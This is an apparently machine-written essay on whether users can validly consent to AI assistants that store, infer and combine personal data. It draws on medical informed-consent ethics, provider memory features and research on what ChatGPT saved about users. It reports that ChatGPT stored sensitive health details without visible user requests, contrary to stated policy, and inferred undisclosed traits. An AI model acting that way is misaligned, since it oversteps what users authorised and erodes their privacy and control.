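# Can users consent to an AI assistant that profiles them and influences how they think?

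## What makes consent valid?

Many AI assistants now remember information about a user from one conversation and use it in later ones. They can also infer things the user never stated, such as their mood, health or income. Together, this information forms a profile that the assistant can use to personalise its answers. Over months of use, those answers may change the user's beliefs, preferences or habits of thought, whether or not the provider intends it. For all of this, the provider usually relies on one agreement, which the user gives by pressing a button or leaving a default setting alone.

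Whether that agreement is good enough depends on what valid consent requires. Medicine has long studied this question under the name of informed consent, which is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after learning and understanding what matters to the decision.

Suppose Joan uses an AI assistant for letters and recipes. While writing a letter, she sees an offer to let the assistant remember details from her conversations so that it can give her more useful answers. She presses "accept" and keeps writing. By spring she has asked it about her poor sleep, her brother's debts and a quarrel with her manager, and it gives her different answers from the ones it gives her neighbour.

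### What consent does

Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd compared it to magic in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), because a person can create and remove other people's rights and obligations just by deciding to. In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book on consent in criminal law, she writes that, for example, consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a game of football.

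Consent usually permits only specific acts. Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum's *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that succeeds in waiving a right, and notes how precisely people waive their rights. A patient who lets a doctor draw blood has not given anyone else permission to put a needle in the same arm, or given the doctor permission to hug him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to another person's action under a certain description. Joan agreed to an assistant that remembers details. If keeping a file of guesses about her health is a different act, she has not yet agreed to it.

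A good outcome does not replace permission. Doctors may not transfuse a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood on religious grounds, even when the patient will otherwise die. Philosophers disagree about why. Some appeal to autonomy, a person's control over their own life, and others to the patient's welfare, public trust in doctors, or the prevention of deceit and assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes counterexamples to each account. The rule stands despite this disagreement, and if it also holds outside medicine, getting better answers from an assistant that remembers her does not settle whether Joan agreed to be remembered.

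### The conditions

Lawyers, doctors and philosophers broadly agree on the parts of informed consent. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their history and theory of the subject, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) list five: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consenting.

Competence is the ability to perform a task, in this case deciding, and it varies with the task and the moment. A patient in an acute manic phase may be unable to decide about treatment but able to do so a month later. Any cut-off produces two kinds of error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* treats both as serious. Treating an incapable person as capable leaves them unprotected, and treating a capable person as incapable takes away their power to direct their own life. Nothing suggests that Joan lacks competence, but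 a button on a screen also accepts clicks from people who do.

Courts have used three standards to decide how much a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires what doctors customarily disclose, the reasonable person standard requires what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and the individual standard requires what this particular patient would find relevant, given her own aims. Courts in the United States, England and Wales have largely moved away from the professional standard. It would serve Joan badly too, because an industry that customarily told its users very little would meet it. Longer notices don't always help, because a form that lists every serious risk can grow so long that people stop taking it in.

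Bromwich and Millum argue that valid consent requires relatively little understanding. A person must understand that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. The last requirement can go unmet even when nobody lies. In their example, a doctor tells a patient named Vincent that she will insert a needle into his arm to take a sample of muscle. He imagines the thin kind that nurses use for blood tests and passes up the chance to look at the equipment beforehand, but she means a much wider one, which he would have refused. Bromwich and Millum require Vincent and his doctor to mean the same kind of needle, though they need not picture the same object.

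Joan has a similar problem with the word "remember". She may take it to mean keeping a list of things she has told the assistant. If the provider also means drawing conclusions about her, they understand the word differently, and her consent is in doubt even on this undemanding account.

Other philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent, because a doctor who explains well has done her part and a patient who ignores the explanation is responsible for not understanding it. But a clinician who notices that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk ought at least to try again, even after an excellent first explanation, and the opportunity view does not easily explain that duty. Many participants in medical trials misunderstand important points after a formal explanation, and Joan had no clinician who could notice if she had misunderstood.

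Consent isn't voluntary if it is obtained by coercion, which is roughly a threat to make someone seriously worse off. Ethicists also worry about offers so attractive that they cloud judgment, and about people with no decent alternative, such as a poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Philosophers dispute whether lacking a decent alternative undermines consent. A rich patient who must take a very unpleasant drug or die has no decent alternative either, yet her doctor surely does nothing wrong by giving it to her. One proposed test is whether the offer itself unfairly takes options away. A provider passes that test if it lets Joan decline memory and keep the assistant. A provider that threatened to withdraw an assistant she had come to depend on if she declined would be much harder to defend.

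The other party has to be able to recognize the act of agreement. A signature counts, and so does a patient silently holding out an arm to a nurse with a needle, because both people know what the gesture means. Silence without such a shared understanding is weaker, and some writers call presumed consent a fiction. Joan at least pressed something, while a user whose memory feature was on from the start, and who never opened the settings, made no such gesture.

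In medicine, unlike in most bargains, people must be able to withdraw their consent. Someone who has sold a car cannot undo the sale by changing their mind, but a patient or research participant can stop an invasive procedure that way. This suggests that medical consent is meant to give people continuing control as well as a chance to authorise the procedure at the start. Joan's agreement resembles both kinds because she accepted a company's terms, as a buyer does, but what she accepted continues for as long as she uses the assistant.

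### Nuremberg and Helsinki

These conditions became rules for medical research after a trial at Nuremberg. From December 1946 to July 1947, American judges heard the case against 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, accused of murder and torture in experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) traces the ten principles of the Nuremberg Code to this trial. Defence lawyers argued that American researchers had also run dangerous experiments on prisoners, so the prosecution had to explain what made such experiments permissible. Its witness Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist, testified that no written principles of research had existed before December 1946, when the American Medical Association adopted the ones he had drafted for the trial.

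The judges went further than Ivy. Their first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires legal capacity, free power of choice and enough understanding to make an enlightened decision. It also makes the experimenter personally responsible for checking the quality of the consent, a duty the experimenter may not safely delegate. The ninth principle gave subjects a new right to end the experiment, but only if they have reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible. Ivy had conceded in court that subjects might sometimes be unable to withdraw, as in malaria experiments where researchers had already infected them.

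Shuster wrote that by 1997 no nation had adopted the whole Nuremberg Code as law, and much of its influence came through later rules modeled on it. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) required less than the Code. When research was part of a patient's treatment, doctors should obtain consent "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". When research had no therapeutic value for the subject, free and informed consent was required, the subject could withdraw at any time, and the researcher remained responsible even after the subject agreed. The declaration also advised special caution with experiments that might alter a subject's personality. The 1975 version extended the requirement of informed consent to all research on human beings and told doctors to inform each subject of the freedom to withdraw at any time.

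### Authorisation and procedure

Rules of this kind gave "informed consent" a second meaning, and Faden and Beauchamp build their theory on the difference between the two. In the first sense, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to act, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not authorised it, and neither has a patient who merely obeys the doctor. Someone who authorises an act also knowingly accepts part of the responsibility for it. In the second sense, informed consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, which may require a signature, a witness or a day's wait.

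Authorisation and effective consent can occur separately. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a 19-year-old student who, after careful thought, gives a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is 21. Carol has authorised the operation, but the hospital does not have effective consent. A patient could also give effective consent without authorising the procedure under a North Carolina statute of the time, which treated a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

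Faden and Beauchamp consider one set of consent rules better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more real authorisations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer agreements that fall short of authorisation. They allow that cost and efficiency can justify looser rules, but they put the burden of proof on whoever defends those rules.

Click-through consent, in which a user agrees by pressing a button or continuing to use a service under its default settings, easily counts as consent in the procedural sense if it meets the legal definition. A user's click gives the provider a dated record, but it is poor evidence that she authorised the provider to profile her.

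One objection is that medical standards should not apply to a user's click at all. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research because it developed there, and they note that contracts and leases use other language. In most commerce, the law does not make a seller disclose everything relevant or check that the buyer has understood it. A provider could fairly ask why an assistant should be treated differently from a car, and part of the answer is how much is at stake.

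### Why the stakes matter

Few people object when someone agrees to something minor with little information. A nurse with a long queue doesn't have to explain the remote risks of a clean needle to every patient. As the possible harm grows, a mistake about what one has agreed to becomes more serious, and it becomes more reasonable to require that the person really understand. In the 1980s, a US President's Commission on medical ethics proposed a sliding scale for competence, in which a person needs more ability to count as able to choose or refuse an intervention when its risks or benefits are greater. Many ethicists now apply the same idea to information and voluntariness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strong consent procedures tend to be necessary where an intervention is risky, has a high impact or touches contested values, and where the practitioner has conflicting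 interests and little supervision.

The scale can give those in charge a reason to set aside choices they dislike. The psychiatrist Willard Gaylin argued that a child's refusal of a safe and very beneficial treatment should carry less weight than the same child's acceptance of it, so the outcome helps decide whose decision counts. Faden and Beauchamp observe that such standards reflect welfare and social interests as well as respect for the person's own choice. For an assistant, though, the scale mostly affects the provider, which has to do more to obtain valid consent. Joan's refusal is effective even if she has no special understanding.

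Joan's consent doesn't need to meet a high standard for an assistant to remember that she cooks without nuts. The standard is higher for a company with its own commercial interests to keep a profile of her sleep, her family's debts and her state of mind, and higher still for the assistant to influence how she thinks. Yet the same click covers all three, and she made it when the profile was empty and the stakes looked lowest.

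### One act or a class of acts

Specific consent covers a described act, while broad consent covers a class of future acts that the person knows only in outline. Medical researchers turned to broad consent for biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for later studies, because asking every donor about every new study had become very burdensome. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* describes the usual arrangement, in which donors agree at enrolment to the biobank's overall aims and governance. Researchers may then reuse the material without asking again if the new study falls within that scope and meets other requirements, such as ethics committee approval. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* distinguishes broad consent from blanket consent, which permits any future use without limit.

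Critics object that nobody can tell donors the risks of studies that no one has yet conceived. The problem worsens over time. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025) describes a healthy 25-year-old patient who gives a biobank a sample and unlimited access to present and future health records. Years later, those records may include mental illness, substance use or domestic violence. The patient might now refuse, but usually nobody asks, and few people remember giving this permission after a decade or two. Patients can still withdraw, but that right does little for those who have forgotten they consented.

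Joan is in much the same position, except that her record grows faster. She agreed once, and that agreement covers every later conversation and whatever the system infers from it. Unless the provider limits what it may do with her profile, and someone enforces those limits, her consent is closer to blanket consent than to the kind biobanks defend.

The user is competent, nobody threatened her, and she pressed the button to agree. Two questions about her consent remain. One is whether it can be informed when she gives it in a moment, in advance, and about inferences she may never see. The other is whether she can freely revoke it. To do so, she would need to be able to stop new collection, stop the provider from using what it already holds, and have it deleted, all without losing an assistant she has come to rely on. It is less clear what revoking consent could mean for a change in her thinking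 that has already happened.

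## What do users of AI assistants agree to?

Joan agreed to an assistant that remembers details. That can mean a list of notes, a written summary of who she is, access to her old conversations, or access to her email as well, depending on the company, the kind of account and the country she lives in. As of late 2026, the main assistants (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot) all have memory that works in broadly the same way. The companies differ more in what they turn on by default and what they show the user.

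### How an assistant remembers

The language model that writes an assistant's answers does not store conversations. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only the text it is given: the provider's instructions, the current conversation and anything else the provider's software adds. When Joan opens a new conversation, the model no longer receives the old one. To provide memory, the software stores written notes about her, selects some of them when she comes back, and gives them to the model along with her message. The model then uses a note much as it would use something she had just typed.

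ChatGPT stores its notes with a tool named "bio", a program that the model can run by writing a command. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced this process in the records of real users. When the model treats something in a user's message as useful for later, it sends a short sentence to bio, which stores it.

Suppose Joan asks an AI assistant in March to make an email sound less grumpy, and mentions that she has been awake since three again. The software might store the sentence "User has trouble sleeping". When she asks for a weekly timetable in May, the software adds that sentence to the conversation, and the timetable leaves her mornings free. She may well like the timetable, but she has no reason to connect it with the email.

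OpenAI calls notes of this kind saved memories. According to its help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, they include details the user asks ChatGPT to remember and details ChatGPT saves unprompted as useful context. They stay until the user deletes them.

A second source is the user's past conversations. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, from OpenAI, gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. What ChatGPT takes from old chats can change over time, and OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on how much of the history it can draw on. ChatGPT looks for relevant material only when this is likely to improve an answer. Claude has a similar search on paid plans, which appears as a step in the conversation.

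The third source is a summary. OpenAI's newer version of memory continually rewrites a general description of the user instead of adding to a list. Gemini has had a summary since November 2026, which sorts details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). Anthropic's Claude used to summarize the user's conversations every 24 hours, but on most accounts it now saves separate topics during the conversation.

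Finally, the assistant may read data from other services. ChatGPT can use files and connected apps such as Gmail on some plans. Google's Personal Intelligence feature connects Gemini to a subscriber's email, calendar, documents, photos, searches and YouTube history. Google advertises that the feature can offer insights about the user's relationships and the people in her life, who haven't agreed to this.

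A user can check only part of this. Some ChatGPT answers list "Sources", such as a past chat or an email, but OpenAI warns that the list may leave out factors that shaped the answer. It also says that the memory summary omits some of what ChatGPT can use. Remembered details can affect both how ChatGPT writes and what it finds, because it may put a user's location or diet into a web search. Joan could read her summary carefully, correct it, and still not know why she got a particular answer.

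### What is on from the start

Many users never press a button as Joan did, because the company has already turned memory on.

| Assistant and account | Memory at the start | What the user sees | Sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | OpenAI's help article gives no default | "Sources" under some answers; a summary on some accounts | Can enter memory if the user shares them |
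| Gemini, personal | On by default at its 2025 launch and in the UK in 2026 | A switch in the settings; a separate card for connecting apps | Can affect answers if the user has shared them |
| Claude: Free, Pro and Max | On by default | A one-time notice when Claude first declines to save something sensitive | Off unless the user opts in |
| Copilot with a Microsoft 365 account | On by default | A question before saving some details; a "Memory updated" notice | Microsoft says consumer Copilot does not remember them |

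When Google introduced Gemini's memory of past chats in August 2025, it said in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* that the setting was on by default. In February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that free users were starting to get it everywhere except Europe. When it launched in the UK in April, Google explained in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* where to turn the setting off, but mentioned no screen asking users to turn it on. *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*, from The Decoder, reports that the setting was also on by default in the wider European launch.

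This is hard to reconcile with Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which says that Google relies on users' consent as its legal basis for Memory in the EU and the UK. Data protection law there requires a clear affirmative act for consent, and its preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. Unless Google also shows these users something to agree to, a person who simply kept using Gemini has not consented in the law's sense or made any recognisable gesture of agreement.

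In the same notice, Google also lists tailoring answers with a user's past conversations among its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not depend on the user's agreement. So Google relies on a European user's consent for one use of her old chats but not for a very similar one, and few users could tell the two apart.

Connecting other apps is different, because Google asks first. In March 2026 eligible subscribers in the United States saw a card with the choices "Connect all", "Choose apps" and "Don't connect". This looks much more like consent, and it lets a person share her calendar without her photos. But some of what it involves is not on the card. To connect Google Photos, the user must also turn on face grouping, pick out her own face and let Google estimate missing locations. Once she sets up Personal Intelligence, it is on in every new chat unless she turns it off for that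 chat.

Anthropic's consent rules for Claude's memory depend mainly on the topic. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on for individual accounts and off for organisations until an owner turns it on. By default, Claude doesn't store information about topics such as health, race, religion, politics or gender identity. The first time it declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice offering to include such topics in future. If the user accepts, Claude shows another notice each time it saves something about one of them. Claude never stores some details, including immigration status, criminal history and financial account numbers, even if the user asks.

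For Joan, this would probably mean that Claude leaves out her poor sleep until she opts in. It is less clear whether Claude would leave out her brother's debts, since money is not on Anthropic's list of examples. The notice has one advantage over a general offer made on the first day, because it appears when she has just mentioned something private and so has a real example of what she would be agreeing to. The setting also applies only to what she says afterwards, whereas a ChatGPT user who turns memory on later may find that it draws on conversations already in her history, including ones she had while it was off.

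Microsoft's help article for people with work accounts describes two ways in which Copilot saves memories. Copilot asks the user whether to save information that seems important, and it also saves what it infers from chats as memories, which the user can then manage. Only the first comes close to specific consent, because the user is asked about each detail instead of having to look through a list of conclusions afterwards.

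Some settings also cover more than they used to. At work, a single control named Enhanced Personalization governs Copilot's memory, and Microsoft turns it on by default. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) reported in October that the control now covers a feature that learns from Teams chats, meeting transcripts and emails. Administrators and employees can only turn the entire control on or off, so an employee who was content with what it covered before would have to give that up to avoid the new feature.

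In February, Windows Latest's *Microsoft Copilot Usage Data* (2026) reported something similar in the consumer version. Copilot automatically used data from Bing, MSN and Edge, and the switch for this was in the "Memory" tab. Information can also go the other way, as in Microsoft's example of a user who chats about a holiday and then sees travel content on Bing and MSN. Microsoft also says that consumer Copilot keeps details such as a person's name, interests and goals, but no demographic or other sensitive data.

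A provider could answer that being remembered is a normal part of working with someone. Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over*, an announcement from November 2026, compares Copilot to colleagues, whom people expect to understand their preferences and ways of working. The comparison explains why users might want memory, but a colleague usually learns about Joan while she is in the room, and she has a fair idea of what he knows. He hasn't read her email, and if he draws the wrong conclusion about her, he will sooner or later say something that reveals it.

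Whether users can inspect the record also depends on their account. Google officially limited its Memory summary to users in the United States who were at least 18 and had a paid plan, although free users elsewhere already had the memory feature. Keverenge found that the summary worked in a web browser on a free account outside the United States, but did not appear in the mobile app. Anthropic says its settings page lists everything Claude remembers, while OpenAI says its summary is incomplete.

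### What ChatGPT saved about its users

To see what ChatGPT's memory had done in practice, Dash and colleagues used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them. They recruited ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed the histories of 80 people who requested their data and donated it, and found 2,050 saved memories belonging to 65 of them.

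Only 84 of the memories, about 4%, followed a message in which the researchers detected a request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% on its own. The researchers searched for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they would have missed requests phrased differently, and the true figure may be a little below 96%. Only 25 users had made any detected request, so at least 40 others had memories saved without one.

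None of this broke OpenAI's rules, which allow ChatGPT to save useful information without being asked. A user who knowingly turned the feature on might say that this was the point of it. But nearly everything in the record was saved under a general permission, without the user deciding whether to save that particular fact, so the quality of the general permission matters much more.

About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. About 7%, or roughly 140 of the 2,050 memories, contained data in the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and political opinions and get stronger legal protection. Health was the most common of these, and 35% of users had some health information saved. Under OpenAI's stated policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. But users had visibly requested only 84 memories, so even if all of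 those were sensitive, dozens of other sensitive memories were saved without a visible request.

I would treat the 28% and 7% figures as approximate. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the memories, then checked a sample of 100 by hand. On the legal categories, the two checkers agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time on average.

The labels were more reliable for psychological content, where people and the model agreed 93% of the time. About 52% of the memories included information about the user's mental state, such as feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family, or fearing failure in major career decisions. But 73% of these psychological memories fell under "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, from wanting to eat better to wanting to change one's whole life. Only 14% recorded emotions. The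 52% is therefore less alarming than it sounds, although goals tend to last longer than moods, so a record of them stays useful for longer.

Dash and colleagues contrast this with the profiles that advertising platforms build. An advertiser can do a lot by knowing that a person belongs to a group interested in running. An assistant's notes are more likely to record what a person is trying to achieve and what gets in their way. According to one saved memory, a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to doctors. Few people would think to mention this if asked what they had agreed to let a company know.

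The last headline figure is that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said. This is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's history, so it isn't quite an accuracy score. A long history contains most common words, which makes overlap more likely. The history also included earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could support a later one. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the figure fell to 47%.

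In a second, more informative test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate how well the user's full history supported each memory. It classed 77% as directly stated, paraphrased or summarised, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Even so, by GPT-4o's ratings, more than a fifth of the memories, roughly 470, went beyond what the user had said.

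The study has other limits. Its users were volunteers, mostly from the United States and Europe, and 58 of the 80 were men. Heavy users may accumulate more memories than occasional ones. Most importantly, the researchers could count only the notes that went through the "bio" tool. They could not see what ChatGPT drew from past chats without writing a note, or the continually updated summary that OpenAI now offers. Their count is best read as a minimum for one part of ChatGPT's memory.

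As a remedy, the researchers also built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what a message would reveal and suggests a less personal wording. To make it, they trained smaller, openly available models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking. Someone about to write that he really needs to quit smoking cannabis might instead ask for strategies for quitting cannabis. The researchers tested the tool on about 36 messages. Two of them reviewed the rewritten versions and judged nearly all of them more private, and the answers remained useful in about nine cases out of ten.

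I doubt that rewording would protect users for long. In the same data, a question about a sentence from Schopenhauer, with no personal detail in it, led to a note that the user was exploring his philosophy. A system that takes notes on impersonal questions could also take one when a user asks an impersonal question about quitting cannabis. The tool also requires effort from the user on every message, and people turn to an assistant to avoid that effort.

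### Working out what the user never said

Some of the notes in the study were guesses. When one ChatGPT user asked for bands like Nirvana, the system recorded "User likes Nirvana." The guess was sensible and harmless, but the user might have been asking for someone else. Another user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and the system recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet.

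Language models are good at such guesses because they have learned from vast amounts of text which facts about people tend to go together. They can guess a trait that a user never mentions, because her word choice, local expressions, mealtimes and the prices she calls expensive all narrow down who she might be. Weak clues from conversations months apart can together be strong evidence.

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues tested whether language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from real people's comments on Reddit, a discussion website. The best model, GPT-4, was right about 85% of the time on its first guess and about 95% of the time within three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one of their examples, a person complains about getting stuck at a junction while waiting to make a hook turn. Drivers make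 that manoeuvre mainly in Melbourne, so the comment reveals the writer's likely city without naming it.

The test covered only traits that a careful reader could find, because people had worked out the correct answers from the same profiles. It also used models from 2023. These limits give users little reassurance, because current models are better at this sort of reasoning, and an assistant with memory can draw on private conversations, where people are usually franker than in public comments.

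Suppose that over a few weeks Joan asks an AI assistant which meals settle a queasy stomach, which cheeses are safe to eat, and whether an airline would let her fly in June. Each question is ordinary, but together they suggest that she is pregnant, which she may not have told her family. If the software saves this conclusion as a note, she can find the note and delete it. But the model may instead infer the pregnancy while answering a later question, from old chats that the software includes in its input, and suggest a drink without alcohol. Then there is no note for her to delete, and the model can draw the same conclusion whenever it is given those chats again.

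Wrong inferences create a different problem. If Joan asks how to spread out repayments without saying that the debts are her brother's, the system may conclude that she is in financial trouble and steer her towards cheaper holidays for the next year. She could correct the mistake if she saw it, but it would be hard to notice because the advice would suit someone only slightly different from her.

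### What one click covers

One click, or one default that Joan leaves alone, can permit five separate things.

- Storing means that the provider keeps what she wrote, such as the fact that she sleeps badly. All four companies let users turn this part of memory off. Use of the stored text to train new models is a further matter, and ChatGPT has a separate setting for it.
- Inferring means drawing conclusions she did not state. She can switch this off only by giving up more than inference, usually the whole memory feature. Gemini offers a partial way round, since she can turn Memory off and write down by hand what she wants it to know.
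- Combining means joining her conversations to other records, such as email, photos or browsing. Google asks a separate question before connecting its apps to Personal Intelligence. In the workplace version of Copilot, one switch covers both memory and what it learns from work messages.
- Adapting means giving her different answers because of what the system holds. She can avoid this for one conversation with a temporary chat, though in ChatGPT she must choose the unpersonalised kind before it starts.
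- Influencing, the change in her own thinking, has no switch of its own, because it happens in Joan and not in the software. Turning memory off would remove only the part of the influence that depends on knowing her.

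## How well do medical research participants understand what they agree to?

With one click, Joan can permit five different things, from storing what she writes to influencing how she thinks. People who join medical trials also agree to several things at once, which may include a randomly chosen treatment, extra blood tests, some added risk, and researchers reading their medical records. Unlike Joan, they usually receive a written form and talk to a doctor or nurse before they sign. Researchers have been testing participants' understanding since at least the early 1980s, so there is plenty of evidence on how well people understand a complicated agreement after someone has tried to explain it.

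### What participants understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of 135 groups of people, mostly patients in trials or the parents of children in trials. It excluded studies of people with cognitive problems and studies that tested better ways of explaining trials, so the results should be close to ordinary practice. The confidence interval in the table is the range that probably contains the true average.

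| What the person had to understand | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
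| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| Success was uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

Tam and colleagues say that people who miss the uncertainty have a "therapeutic misconception", though the term usually means mistaking research for care.

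A placebo is an inactive treatment that looks like the real one, and randomisation means that chance decides who gets which treatment. Only about half of participants understood each concept. Few patients will have met these ideas before, and randomisation goes against what they expect of a doctor, who normally chooses the treatment that seems best for them.

The top of the table is worrying too, because about a quarter of participants did not know they were taking part in research and about a quarter did not know they could leave. Even on Bromwich and Millum's undemanding account, valid consent requires a person to know what she is consenting to, so a participant who thinks she is simply receiving treatment has not consented to research, however carefully someone explained it.

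Understanding varied widely between groups. People with less education were less likely to understand placebo, randomisation and the freedom to withdraw, and critically ill patients were less likely to understand confidentiality or be able to name a risk. Sex made no difference. Participants in early trials, which test a drug's safety and dose, knew more about the risks than participants in later trials, but less about the purpose.

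Participants in low-income countries were less likely to understand that participation was voluntary and that they could withdraw. Tam and colleagues suggest that some may not dare to refuse or leave because they fear their doctor's disapproval. If so, some answers scored as misunderstanding accurately described the participant's own situation, and a clearer form would not have helped.

The studies covered about 30 years, and understanding did not improve significantly on any of the thirteen points. Tam and colleagues also examined the period after the World Health Organization issued guidelines for running trials well, and again found no change. They suggest that participants may already understand as much as they can, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough to improve understanding, or the analysis may have been too weak to detect an improvement.

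The last explanation is plausible because the studies asked different questions of very different people, and those differences could hide a modest improvement. The first is harder to believe because some groups did much better than the average, and better consent forms have raised scores in trials.

### Understanding all of it

A person joining a trial needs to understand several of these points together, but the table does not give the share of people who did. It gives a separate average for each point, including 69.6% for purpose, 67.0% for risks, 74.0% for benefits, 66.2% for confidentiality and 75.8% for withdrawal.

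In the best case, everyone who misunderstands any of the five points is among the 34 who misunderstand confidentiality, and the other 66 understand all five.

The shares who misunderstand each point are 30.4%, 33.0%, 26.0%, 33.8% and 24.2%, which add up to 147.4%. The 100 people therefore make about 147 mistakes between them. If those mistakes are spread as widely as possible, everyone makes at least one, so it is possible that nobody understands all five points.

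If understanding one point made a person no more or less likely to understand another, the share who understood all five would be 0.696 × 0.670 × 0.740 × 0.662 × 0.758, or about 17%. The real share is probably higher, because someone who reads the form carefully or has more education is likely to do better on several points at once.

This calculation is only an illustration, because each of the five averages comes from a different set of studies. But it shows that even if about 70% of participants understand each point, very few may understand the whole agreement.

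*Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports on participants in a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia, who were each tested on five points. Although 75% understood the benefits, only 26.3% knew that the survey was for research, so at most about a quarter could have understood all five points.

Beskow and Weinfurt's *Exploring understanding of “understanding”* (2019) reports a more encouraging result. In a national online survey in the United States, people read a consent form for a biobank and took a short quiz on the points that a panel of experts had judged essential. Anyone who got a question wrong reread that part of the form and tried another question on it. About two-thirds ended with a perfect score. About a third did not, even though they had just read the form and had a second chance at every mistake.

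### Results from questionnaires alone

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) used stricter criteria. It included only studies that tested knowledge with a questionnaire and published the questions, which excluded interviews and studies that only asked people whether they felt informed. Fourteen studies qualified.

Participants' understanding varied widely. The share who understood randomisation ranged from 10% among rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96% in one group of volunteers for an HIV vaccine trial in the United States. The share who understood that they were free to withdraw ranged from 63% to 100%. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants understood that taking part was voluntary, but only 21% of rural participants did.

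Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's results suggest that participants' understanding depends heavily on who is asked and how, and that it is seldom complete. In Botswana, about nine in ten participants answered correctly about risks, and in a Swedish cancer study more than 80% understood randomisation. Their conclusion that only a small minority of patients understood placebo, randomisation and risks is therefore stronger than their results support.

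Twelve of the fourteen studies in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review are also in Tam and colleagues' analysis, so the review doesn't independently confirm that analysis. It does show the spread of results that a pooled average hides. They also expect patients in ordinary medical care to understand less than trial participants, because doctors probably explain research more thoroughly than routine treatment. That is plausible, but they had no data on ordinary care to test it.

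### How researchers test understanding

Some of the spread in results comes from differences in how studies measure understanding. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 studies in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* and found four main methods: standard questionnaires, quizzes the researchers write themselves, interviews with participants, and analysis of the consent conversation, sometimes from a recording.

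The type of question matters because it is easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one. In Tam and colleagues' analysis, participants did worse on questions about the study's purpose, voluntary participation and withdrawal when they had to answer in their own words. About two-thirds understood the risks, but only 55% could name one.

A person can also repeat a fact without being able to use it. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* describes a test with eleven factual questions and one that required an inference. Participants got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% of participants got the inference question right, whether they had watched a video or read a form. One question is weak evidence, since it may have been a hard one, but a test with only factual questions would not have revealed the problem.

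The most widely used instrument is the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, or QuIC. In the first part, participants answer "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" to 20 statements about the trial. In the second, they rate how well they understood 14 aspects of it. Researchers score the first part in different ways. Under the original rules, "unsure" earns half marks, so a person who is unsure about everything scores 50 out of 100.

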